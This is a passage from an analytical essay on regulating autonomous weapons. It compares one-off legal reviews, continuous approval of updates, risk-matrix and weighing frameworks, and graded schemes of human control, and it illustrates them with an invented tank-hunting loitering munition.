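### Whether a pass-or-fail test has to freeze anything

The freezing argument fails because how often people can apply a test doesn't depend on how many results it can have. Britain tests most older cars for roadworthiness every year. Each car passes or fails, but its owner can still fit new brakes between tests. A pilot's pre-flight checks are also pass-or-fail, and they cover only the next flight.

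An army has to choose between leaving a certified weapon unchanged and using an uncertified one only if reviewers test each design just once. The main advocates of a threshold don't propose that. Article 36 wants changed weapons reviewed again, and gives the example of an armed drone that a person operates directly. If an army reconfigured the drone to take its targeting instructions from a separate computer, reviewers would have to assess the two together, even if the drone looked the same.

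People can also apply the test to each use of a weapon. The same weapon might satisfy Roff and Moyes's four elements on an empty plain and fail them in a town. The online forum Just Security notes that commanders can restrict a weapon to a defined area, specific categories of military objective or a limited period. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that legal reviews should help inform commanders about how to use such technology lawfully, so a review would still have a role after the weapon passes it.

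This answers the argument logically but leaves practical difficulties. A commander who can see how many civilians are in a field still can't see that last night's software update doubled the weapon's false alarms. To judge a particular use, the commander needs test results for the current version from someone else. Repeated tests also take time, and an army under attack may not wait for them. If a weapon learns during its mission, even results from the morning of launch might no longer hold when it reaches the target.

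The complaint that a pass hides residual risk is about how reviewers report their findings. A commander who is told only that a weapon is "approved" learns very little, but reviewers could also publish error rates or approve the weapon only for certain uses. The ICRC's 2019 article says that a reviewer may need to impose measures that keep enough human control over how a weapon selects and attacks its targets.

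### An update with a cost

Much depends on when and how reviewers apply the test. In a made-up example, an army has a loitering munition that hunts for tanks. In tests, version 1 missed 30 of every 100 tanks and mistook 2 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. The enemy then hangs tyres on its tanks, and version 1 starts to miss 60 of every 100. Engineers retrain the software, and version 2 misses only 20 of every 100 tanks, with or without tyres. But because version 2 accepts more irregular shapes, it mistakes 6 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks.

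The army might use the munition in two places. One is an open front with 100 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles. The other is a town with 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles. If the army sends enough munitions to strike everything they take for a tank, the average results once the tyres appear are:

| Place | Tanks found, version 1 | Tanks found, version 2 | Civilian vehicles struck, version 1 | Civilian vehicles struck, version 2 |
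|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open front | 40 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Town | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

At the front, the updated weapon would find 40 more tanks and hit one more civilian vehicle in about every five such battles. In the town, it would find 4 more tanks and hit 8 more civilian vehicles.

The freezing argument is right if reviewers approve the munition only once, before it enters service. If the army respects the certificate and keeps version 1, 60 tanks get through at the front. Civilians are in no more danger than before, unless the commander shells the area instead of using the munition. If the army installs version 2 and relies on the old certificate, a commander in the town expects about 4 mistaken strikes and gets about 12.

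Suppose reviewers test every update before release. If they allow at most 5 mistakes per 1,000 civilian vehicles, version 2 fails, and the army can't use it even at the front, where it would do little harm. They could instead allow an average of at most one mistaken strike per operation. Both versions would then pass at the front and fail in the town. This is still a pass-or-fail test, and the army can use the better version where it is needed. But if a review takes three weeks and the enemy changes its disguise every two weeks, each version will be obsolete by the time reviewers approve it.

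Under continuous approval, an authority would give engineers permission in advance to release any update that stays within set limits on a standing series of tests. It would then monitor the results and withdraw any version that exceeded the limits. With the same limit for each operation, version 2 could reach the front within hours. Each update would still pass or fail, and someone would still have to decide how many mistaken strikes to allow.

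Monitoring in the field is likely to make the update look better than it is. Soldiers soon notice the tanks that a munition missed, because those tanks shoot at them. Mistaken strikes are rarer and harder to confirm. With 50 civilian vehicles at the front, version 2 has about a 74 per cent chance of making no mistakes, compared with about 90 per cent for version 1. After one battle, the army would probably have seen the munition find twice as many tanks, with no sign that its rate of mistakes had tripled. The army might then relax the limits and send version 2 into the town.

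### How armies and a medical regulator handle changes

States that take weapons reviews seriously already accept that a changed weapon may need a new review. In its 2019 article, the ICRC says the duty to review covers modifications that alter the functions of a weapon that has already passed, and it expects reviews to become more frequent because software is easy to change. Article 36 (2016) reports that the ICRC also recommends revisiting a review if new evidence emerges after a weapon enters service.

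It is much less clear how often anyone does this. By the ICRC's count in 2019, more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and fewer than 20 were known to have a formal process for legal reviews. Article 36 adds that the reviews have no international oversight body and no agreed international standards. A state could therefore approve its tank-hunting munition once, update it every week and never review it again, and other states would probably not find out.

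The United States has more detailed rules. It isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, governs testing. If engineers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, testers must examine it again and run a regression test on the software, repeating earlier checks to find out whether the change has damaged critical safety features.

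The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Tyres on tanks are an enemy countermeasure, so if a munition is of a type that needs senior approval, retraining it might mean seeking approval again, depending on how the officials read "substantially".

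On paper, American policy doesn't treat approval as permanent, but the requirement for senior approval has a large gap. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive it in cases of "urgent military need", which is when an army would want to rush out an update. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, under the previous version of the directive, that the rules had not yet required a senior review of any weapon.

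McKee and Colclough would speed up the Army's legal reviews by moving some of them closer to the fighting. Lawyers attached to a unit could carry out a preliminary review, with final approval coming later from higher up. Headquarters could also review a basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war check modifications to it. They also want the Army to define a "substantial" change more strictly, including when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics calls for another review. These changes would reduce the delay, but they would also give more of the decision to lawyers who work beside the commanders waiting for the update and who may find it harder to refuse.

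Manufacturers could make reviews faster too. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* advises them to record exactly what changes between versions and to design tests so that each update comes with evidence of compliance. The lawyer who wrote it is advertising for clients, but the advice is sensible, because reviewers who know that an update affects only vehicle recognition can concentrate on that.

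The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the manufacturer should describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

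A company that sells software for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could allow each update only if the updated software missed no more cases and raised no more false alarms than the previous version on a fixed set of test images.

An army could write a similar plan for its tank-hunting munition. The plan would let engineers retrain it to see through new disguises, as long as the rate at which it mistook civilian vehicles for tanks did not rise. Such an update could go out within hours. Version 2, which tripled that rate, would have to go to the reviewers.

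The plan would be harder to enforce for weapons. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, while armies review their own weapons. A hospital can compare the software's reading with the patient's later diagnosis, but an army may never learn what was in a vehicle it destroyed. Weapons also face deliberate deception, which software that detects collapsed lungs does not. An enemy who learned what the munition looked for could disguise lorries as tanks, and testing it on a fixed set of older images would not reveal the problem.

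## The case for managing risk instead

Even after reviewers have tested a weapon many times, someone has to decide how many mistaken strikes are too many. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose a way to decide in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They start with a problem in the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Predictability is a matter of degree, and any weapon an army might realistically use falls between the two extremes, so someone has to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

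They also think it is a mistake to look at predictability alone, because a very unpredictable weapon that can do almost no damage might be acceptable in some conditions. They would estimate the whole risk, allowing for the quality of the evidence, and then ask how much risk the community will accept in return for what the weapon offers.

### Where the risk comes from

The framework comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The risk from a flood depends on how much rain falls, how many people live on the flood plain, how many of them live in basements, and whether the town has barriers and a warning system. Blanchard and colleagues apply the same four headings to weapons:

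- Hazard is whatever could do the harm. It includes how much the weapon does by itself, how well it recognises targets, whether it learns, how large its warhead is, and how far and how long it can fly.
- Exposure covers everyone and everything within reach, such as civilians, the army's own troops, power plants and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is how badly the harm would affect them. Civilians who can't afford to leave the area are more vulnerable, as are people who depend on medical devices.
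- Response is what people have done to limit the harm. Engineers can add geofencing (software that confines a weapon to a set area), a time limit or a remote shutdown, and governments can require audits and make someone liable.

These factors can combine in several ways. Dust on a sensor and a poor target description might independently raise the chance of a mistake. Other factors make each other worse, as when a long flight leaves an operator unsure what is on the ground and jamming then cuts off the video. One failure can also cause others. In the paper's example, a malfunction leads a weapon into a series of unintended attacks.

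Some risks come from outside the weapon. Political pressure may push an army to field it before testing is complete, or allies on a joint mission may follow different rules. Regulation creates risks too, because a strict rule might keep a more accurate weapon out of use. In Crootof's example, a commander has to send a bomber because the rules forbid a precise munition. Risk management would count that outcome against the rule, which a simple test of human control does not do.

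### The matrix

Analysts then rate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. All four headings affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. The two ratings together give a level of risk:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
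| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

A likelihood of 0 means impossible and 1 means certain, so the first column runs up to one chance in five. (The paper also puts a percentage sign on these figures, which would make the column a hundred times narrower, but that doesn't fit its own definition.)

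If analysts think a loitering munition has a 0.15 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle during an operation, and they class that harm as serious, the risk falls in the matrix's "negligible" category.

They then have to judge how strong their evidence is. Blanchard and colleagues follow the risk researcher Terje Aven in grading the evidence behind an estimate as strong, medium or weak, depending on how much relevant data there is, whether the assumptions are sound and whether experts agree. In their example, mistaken targeting in the lowest band of likelihood may count the same as enemy tampering in the next band up, if the evidence is weak for the first and strong for the second. If the munition's 0.15 rests on weak evidence, analysts would treat it as lying between 0.20 and 0.40, which moves the risk from "negligible" to "high", skipping "low".

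The adjustment for weak evidence is one of the framework's most useful features. An army that has never tested its munition near civilian traffic can't pass off a lack of recorded accidents as proof of safety. To get the lower rating, it has to run the tests. (Whether anyone can arrive at a trustworthy 0.15 in the first place is a separate problem.)

### Weighing a principle against a military interest

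The rating doesn't settle whether to allow the weapon. For that, Blanchard and colleagues want the community concerned to weigh the principles of humanitarian law and just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight, against the military interest in using the weapon. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

- I is how seriously the weapon would interfere with a principle, such as distinction, in a particular situation. The risk rating largely determines it.
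- Wx is how important the community considers that principle in general.
- C is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the same situation.
- Wy is how important the community considers that interest in general.

The result is W. A high W favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate little risk, while a low W favours the military interest. The natural dividing line is 1, where the two sides weigh the same.

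The paper puts no numbers into the formula, because states have not agreed on levels of risk and any figures might look arbitrary. Suppose, for example, that every quantity scores 1, 2 or 4, and that an army wants to send the munition into a busy town. The interference with distinction is grave (I = 4) and the army's need is moderate (C = 2). The community values distinction and national security equally (Wx = 4 and Wy = 4). Then W = (4 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 2, so distinction outweighs the army's interest and the munition should stay out of the town.

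Regulators could sort weapons this way into broadly acceptable, conditionally acceptable and unacceptable categories. The resulting rules could range from voluntary codes of conduct to bans.

### Where the supervisor fits in

Human supervision comes under three of the four headings. It is part of the hazard because an operator hundreds of miles from a weapon on a long mission knows less about what is happening and reacts more slowly. It is part of the vulnerability when soldiers have too little training or trust the machine too much, and part of the response if someone can suspend an attack or switch the weapon off.

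According to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute where Blanchard works, a person may make a difference because an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack immediately. A program that only advises people poses an indirect risk, since they still have to act on its mistake.

Suppose that a geofence and an operator with a good video link would each cut the munition's chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from 0.30 to 0.15. On strong evidence, either would lower the risk from "high" to "negligible". The army could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper or harder to jam. Article 36 would object that only using an operator keeps a person in control of the attack.

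Blanchard and colleagues evidently mean their framework to complement existing proposals for human control. They cite Roff and Moyes and the ICRC as already treating the regulation of these weapons partly as risk management, and they hope the framework will help states apply rules of the kind the ICRC wants. But their method would also let a state approve a weapon with no human supervisor if other safeguards made the risk low enough. They include ethical and legal values among the things a weapon can harm, so analysts could count the loss of human control as a harm in itself, though a large enough military interest could still outweigh it.

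### What the human is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also approaches these weapons through risk, but her main complaint is that people ask for human control without saying what they want it to achieve. She questioned the demand in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022). *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) distinguishes five purposes that human control might serve, each of which puts the person in a different place.

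If the purpose of human control is safety, she thinks evidence alone should decide where the person goes, which might be at the moment of attack or only at the decision to deploy. If the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, even an arbitrary assignment could work as long as it was clear. For example, the law might make a system's owner liable for malfunctions. People who care about the target's dignity usually want a human to take the last step before someone is killed.

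Her other two purposes are easier to see outside war. For consent and fair procedure, a prisoner may need to understand a parole algorithm well enough to challenge its result. A backup driver in a self-driving car may reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer. Davidovic says only that people should admit when reassurance is their reason for human control, not that it is a good reason.

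The purposes can conflict. If operators of the tank-hunting munition tended to approve bad strikes and block good ones, safety would require removing the operator, but dignity might still require keeping one to approve strikes. A state that asks only for "meaningful human control" has not decided which purpose matters more to it.

Davidovic extended the argument in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025), observing that most proposals for managing the risks of these weapons rely heavily on human control, although people can exercise it in many ways. According to PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute where she is a senior researcher, she wants policies to specify the purpose, type and target of human involvement, with the target being exactly what the policy governs.

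For the munition, the purpose of a rule might be to prevent strikes on civilian vehicles, and its target would be the decision to strike. The type of involvement could be review by an operator, who compares the camera image with the stored description and can reject a match. A separate rule could govern retraining and have an engineer check the new error rates before release. These rules are specific enough for a crew to follow and an inspector to check, unlike an order to use "appropriate human judgment."

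Davidovic also leads PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons* with the philosopher Greg Reichberg. The project, which runs from January 2025 to June 2028, covers the whole process of choosing and attacking targets and the software's whole life, from development to use. Its researchers aim to produce risk assessment tools for manufacturers, procurement teams, investors and users, and to study when interaction between people and machines can reduce ethical risks.

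Under this approach, much of the safety work happens before a weapon is used rather than when it is fired. Regan and Davidovic hold that a state must rigorously test a weapon's safety and reliability before deploying it. *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), a retired officer's proposal in Opinio Juris, also puts testing at the centre of its five-tier hierarchy of risk. Davidovic's *Without a Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) is about reducing the ethical risks of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

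### A legal minimum that rests on risk

Risk management can also lead to a fixed rule. In *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used this approach to argue that the US Congress should require a minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks.

Armies gain most from autonomy when there is too much data for people to read, too little time for them to decide, or no radio link to reach them. The group argues that software is also most dangerous in these conditions, and people are least able to correct it. It cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, which had trained its software on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for tracking refugees until the programme added satellite images of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause failures, for example by corrupting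 the training data.

The group's main proposal is a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the delay if the mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that cannot wait that long would be exempt. The group also wants manufacturers to earn a certificate before they win a contract. Each certified system would come with a document listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

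The evidence for five seconds is thin and comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and they kept improving until about seven. But seeing that a lorry has stopped ahead is easier than judging whether it is military. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a follow-up article, adds that people got worse at telling friend from foe when position data arrived ten seconds late. That is a good argument for fresh data, but it doesn't show how long an operator should spend thinking.

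The group's main example also weakens the case for its five-second minimum. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew had less than ten seconds to react and shot down a British Tornado jet. The minimum would have changed nothing, and the follow-up concedes that it "doesn't fix that problem", though it might make a solution possible.

A delay doesn't guarantee a decision either. Trabucco's imaginary drone would have met a five-second minimum, since it gave its operators fifteen seconds, but it then fired without an answer. The group says its rule would make human approval the norm, but Congress would have to require the approval as well as the pause to achieve that.

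The proposal is still easier to enforce than a limit on risk. An inspector can check a weapon's log for the time between a recommendation and a strike, whereas checking a claimed likelihood of 0.15 could take months of trials. The rule also puts the burden on whoever wants to remove the human. Its weak point is the waiver, which resembles the Pentagon's exception for "urgent military need", although Congress would at least hear about each waiver. The follow-up also acknowledges that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that attack immediately.

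The group wanted a law because it doubted that Pentagon policy was enough. Two months later, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. A Senate committee responded by approving an amendment that would write the existing directive into law. A House bill in July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). Because the bill lists these as alternatives, an army might meet the requirement with someone who only watches a screen.

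### Bands and scores

Blanchard and colleagues call their matrix a starting point and acknowledge that such tables have many critics. Because the matrix groups likelihoods into bands, it rates serious harm "negligible" at a likelihood of 0.19 and "high" at 0.21, though hardly anyone could tell the two estimates apart. It also rates it "negligible" at 0.001, even though the harm is 190 times as likely at 0.19.

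The rating also depends on the period analysts choose, which the authors don't specify. If the munition has a 0.15 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in each operation, and operations are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in ten operations is just over 0.80. The same weapon would be rated a negligible risk over one operation but an extreme risk over a campaign of ten, so an army that wanted approval would have a reason to have it assessed per operation.

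The matrix shows some differences in risk but not others, as the two versions of the tank-hunting munition in the earlier example illustrate. At the open front, version 1 had about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one mistaken strike, and version 2 about 26 per cent. If a mistaken strike counts as serious harm, the update raises the risk from "negligible" to "high", which is a useful warning. In the town, both versions rate "extreme" because both are almost certain to hit at least one civilian vehicle, even though version 2 would hit about 12 and version 1 only 4. Someone choosing between them there would do better to compare how many civilian vehicles each is expected to hit.

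The paper mentions two ways to soften the jump at 0.20. Analysts can let the categories overlap, so that an estimate near a boundary belongs partly to both, or they can replace the bands with continuous scales that show the uncertainty. With either method, analysts would still have to decide what period to use, and the paper acknowledges that people could still disagree about how severe a harm is on a continuous scale.

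That argument matters because relabelling a harm can change the risk rating. At a likelihood of 0.30, "serious" harm makes the risk "high" and "moderate" harm makes it "low". Blanchard and colleagues warn that different regulators, or one regulator at different times, may rate similar weapons differently, until the people bound by the rules stop taking them seriously. They propose stating openly how good the evidence is. This would help outsiders see where a rating came from, but calling evidence "weak" or "medium" is also a judgement, and armies usually judge their own weapons.

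Reviewers who apply a test of human control also make subjective judgements, but they don't have to write down estimates that others can challenge.

### Who sets the tolerance

Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of armed forces, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations to settle how much risk is acceptable. They think the forum should aim for a standard for the whole international community, though they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to that community or who speaks for it.

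This is a more serious weakness than the arbitrary bands. In war, one state gains the military advantage and people in another state bear much of the risk. The formula weighs that gain against their loss as if both fell on a single community. A humanitarian organisation might argue on behalf of civilians, but the civilians in next year's war zone can't take part themselves because nobody knows yet who they are.

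Agreement between governments wouldn't solve this, because under a consensus rule like the CCW's, any government that wanted to accept more risk could block a stricter limit. Just war theory offers some help through its principle of due care, under which soldiers should accept more danger themselves to reduce the danger to noncombatants. A forum could apply this principle by giving little weight to military interests that are only about saving the army trouble or money, though armies would still have to agree to it.

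Advocates of managing risk can fairly reply that a test of human control doesn't give civilians a say either, because states would negotiate what "meaningful" requires. The same governments could insist on a weak definition.

### Whether anything becomes acceptable at a price

In the invented town example, W was 2 and the munition could not be used there. Suppose the army then reports that the town is about to fall, and C rises from 2 to 4. W drops to 1, an even balance. If analysts also decide that the interference with distinction is only moderate, so that I is 2, W drops to 0.5 and the munition can be used. It is no more accurate than before, and just as many civilians are driving around. The authors say that a community should never eliminate a principle altogether, but the formula sets no minimum level of protection.

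The principle of distinction, however, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military need. Defenders of the formula can answer that it weighs the risk of mistakes and does not permit attacks on civilians. Every army already accepts some chance that its shells will hit the wrong people, and the rule of proportionality already involves weighing. This answer works for accidental harm, but the formula would be clearer if it left the ban on deliberate attacks out of the weighing.

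Human Rights Watch starts from the right to life, under which force has to be necessary as well as proportionate, and lethal force is a last resort to protect human life. The right therefore does involve some weighing, but only after other conditions have been met. (Armed conflict has its own, more permissive rules on killing combatants, so the last-resort test matters most in policing.)

Numbers may also change how people think. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the use of quantification in targeting from the Vietnam War to modern AI, and warns that relying too much on computer models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. The article is about software that helps choose targets, so it isn't direct evidence against a regulator's matrix, but the danger is similar. An officer who sees "negligible" on a form may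 stop thinking about the 15 operations in every 100 in which the munition hits a civilian vehicle.

The strongest reply is that a risk scheme can include prohibitions. Blanchard and colleagues allow for complete prohibition and compare their four levels of risk to those of the European Union's AI Act, whose top level is "unacceptable". SIPRI's *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes growing support among states for banning some of these weapons and uses and limiting the rest. Davidovic's work on risk does not rule out bans either. According to BABL AI, where she is chief ethics officer, she raised possible prohibitions on some kinds of warfighting AI in a 2026 talk at an international summit on military AI.

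A prohibition must hold however great the military need, or it won't address the worry that enough need could justify any risk to civilians. States could set a maximum risk to civilians and use the formula only for weapons below it. In the example, the army could not use the munition in the town even if the army's need rose from 2 to 4. If states judged that nearly every realistic use of a category of weapons would exceed the maximum, they could ban the whole category, as the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons that target people. They would then not have to argue over a score for each weapon.

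A scheme that sets a maximum acceptable risk does have a threshold condition, but it doesn't require a minimum of human control. An army could therefore get a prohibited weapon approved by reducing its risk below that maximum. Article 36 would still reject the weapon if no human controlled the attack.

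## The case for control as a matter of degree

Supporters of graded control agree with Article 36 that people must control every weapon, but they think some weapons need more control than others. A rule strict enough to protect people in a town from a munition searching it would make a missile defence such as Phalanx unusable.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) find some existing proposals too permissive and others too restrictive. The Dutch government has held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. That may be enough for a bunker that planners have already located, but not for targets that turn up during the mission. Other proposals would allow weapons no autonomy at all, and so would ban missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the compromise of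 giving every weapon a human supervisor who can stop it. They argue that as weapons get faster, the supervisor will have too little time to judge anything.

### Five levels and a strict default

Their alternative uses the scale they adapted from Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
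3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets using goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini write the exceptions as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part states the level of control required. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, and its surroundings are orderly enough, then level 4 is sufficient.

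They would allow level 3 in two situations. The first is when planners have already chosen the target, so an operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. The second is an attack on people or crewed vehicles in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, because the person approving the attack can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or fly in swarms are harder to predict, so they should generally stay at levels 1 and 2.

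Level 5 is never enough, unless people restrict the area and time so tightly that they are really choosing the target. For example, a commander might fire a salvo of missiles at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles might divide the tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Each missile picks its own target, but Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1 because the commander chose the whole line.

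They are less comfortable with Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" for anything that matches its stored description. It can't loiter, so the operator must be confident there are targets in the box or risk wasting the missile. They call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. An early version of Brimstone worked only this way, which didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. By the same reasoning, a sensor-fused artillery round fired into a field would probably need more human control than it has.

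The strict default matters most for weapons that nobody foresaw. The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and allow the rest under restrictions, so a new weapon outside both bans could operate with a supervisor until states agreed on something stricter. Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep that weapon at level 1 or 2 unless states agreed to loosen the limit, so a deadlock would leave the stricter rule in place. But states would have to adopt the default first, and any navy that relies on Phalanx would probably refuse until it had a written exception.

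### Other ways to control a weapon

The five levels describe only how a person and a program share the choice of target. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, include other kinds of control. In their view, the basic problem is that something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so its users don't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. People can reduce this uncertainty in three ways:

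- They can restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, area, operating time and explosive force, or by making it shut down if it malfunctions.
- They can control the surroundings, for instance by declaring an exclusion zone or putting up barriers to keep civilians out.
- They can interact with the weapon while it operates, by supervising it, vetoing its choices or switching it off.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision, in proportions that vary with the situation. If an enemy can jam the radio link, for example, supervision may fail halfway through the flight, so the commander needs a narrower target description and an automatic shutdown. When a ship faces a volley of missiles too fast for its crew, tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to make up for weak supervision.

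Whatever the mix of controls, users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it is used, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people will probably always need supervision or direct human control, because a soldier may surrender at any moment. They would allow weapons aimed at objects to operate without a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, which makes them more permissive than Amoroso and Tamburrini.

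Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common elements in statements and papers published between 2013 and 2021. Kwik, a lawyer, found five, which he calls facets, and arranged them in the order in which a commander would meet them:

1. Awareness is knowing how the weapon works, what is in the target area, and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy may do to interfere.
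2. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon to a target. It includes the decision not to use a weapon.
3. Context control means restricting the weapon's settings, area and operating time, and possibly keeping a live link to it.
4. Predictability is being able to foresee what the weapon will do.
5. Accountability is being able to hold someone responsible for the result.

The order matters because each facet depends on earlier ones. A commander who doesn't know that a munition confuses tractors with tanks can't sensibly decide whether to send it over farmland. Predictability and accountability result from doing the earlier tasks well and are not further tasks for the commander. Scoring a weapon on all five facets would therefore count some of its strengths twice.

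Kwik could reconcile the proposals on most points, but not on the live link. Some writers insist that people take part in real time, while others deny that the law requires it. Kwik includes the link and leaves open whether it is compulsory. This is a large gap, because the link distinguishes a supervised munition at level 4 from an unsupervised one at level 5.

Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test for the lawyers and officials who review weapons. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would have them consider three factors:

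- Time is how long the weapon could go on to strike after people lose the ability to abort or divert its attack.
- Geography is the size of the area where it might strike, and what kind of area it is.
- Discernment is how carefully the weapon distinguishes its target, and the circumstances around it, before it strikes.

Reviewers would judge the factors together. A weapon that did badly on one or two would have to do very well on the rest.

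Anti-personnel landmines usually allow too little human control because they can kill decades after soldiers lay them and can't distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. Mines in a zone that civilians can't enter would do better on geography. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well on all three factors because it flies for only a few minutes, far above the ground, toward an aircraft the pilot has chosen. Cook places a planned American submarine-hunting vessel in between. It might spend 90 days at sea without human contact, but the navy could require regular contact, shrink its patrol area or narrow its list of targets.

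Cook prefers these factors to categories such as "offensive" and "defensive", which are hard to apply. A missile defence system might fire at an incoming missile, at the launcher across the border, or at a launcher that seems about to fire. This ambiguity is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose level 4 exception covers only defensive weapons. They can partly avoid it because they also require the targets to be objects, which would exclude a launcher with a crew.

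### One munition over the sea and over a town

Cook's test and the five-level scheme can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. A loitering munition, for example, might search for rocket launchers that the enemy mounts on speedboats and lorries. It compares images from its camera with stored ones, and nobody can contact it after launch. One commander wants to send it over a patch of open sea for twenty minutes, after warning civilian boats to stay away. Another wants it to search a town for six hours.

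The munition would probably pass Cook's test over the sea. It is out of contact only briefly, though for longer than an AMRAAM, and there should be few civilians nearby, so its moderate discernment may be good enough. It does badly on both time and geography over the town, where it would need exceptional discernment to pass. Cook's example of high discernment is a drone that looks for one particular target, positively identifies it, and strikes only if the expected harm to bystanders is within limits that a person has approved. A munition that only matches images of launchers is far less discerning.

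Under the five-level scheme, the munition is at level 5 and fails in both places. Limiting it to twenty minutes over a patch of sea is unlikely to be a tight enough restriction, since Amoroso and Tamburrini won't make an exception even for Brimstone, which doesn't loiter. States might agree to allow level 3 at sea. The munition would then need a radio link, and an operator would have to approve each attack.

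Now suppose engineers add a link that lets an operator abort the attack at any time. Cook counts time only from the point when people lose that ability, so the munition rates well on time even during a six-hour flight, however little the operator can see. Its overall rating over the town then depends on how much weight reviewers give each factor. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the link raises the munition only to level 4, which isn't enough for an attack on crewed vehicles in either place.

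| Use | Cook's test | Five-level scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sea, 20 minutes, no contact | Probably passes | Fails |
| Town, 6 hours, no contact | Probably fails | Fails |
| Town, 6 hours, operator can abort | Unclear | Fails |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's answer is better for the town, where an operator would have to notice a mistake among hundreds of lorries and stop it in time. Cook's answer seems better for the sea, if safety is all that matters. Requiring approval there would protect few civilians, and it would let the enemy defeat the munition by jamming its radio. But an operator might spot a crew trying to surrender, which the munition couldn't do.

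### Measuring the human share

The five levels describe what an operator is allowed to decide, but not how much difference the operator makes. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people rubber-stamp a program's choices, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon is really autonomous.

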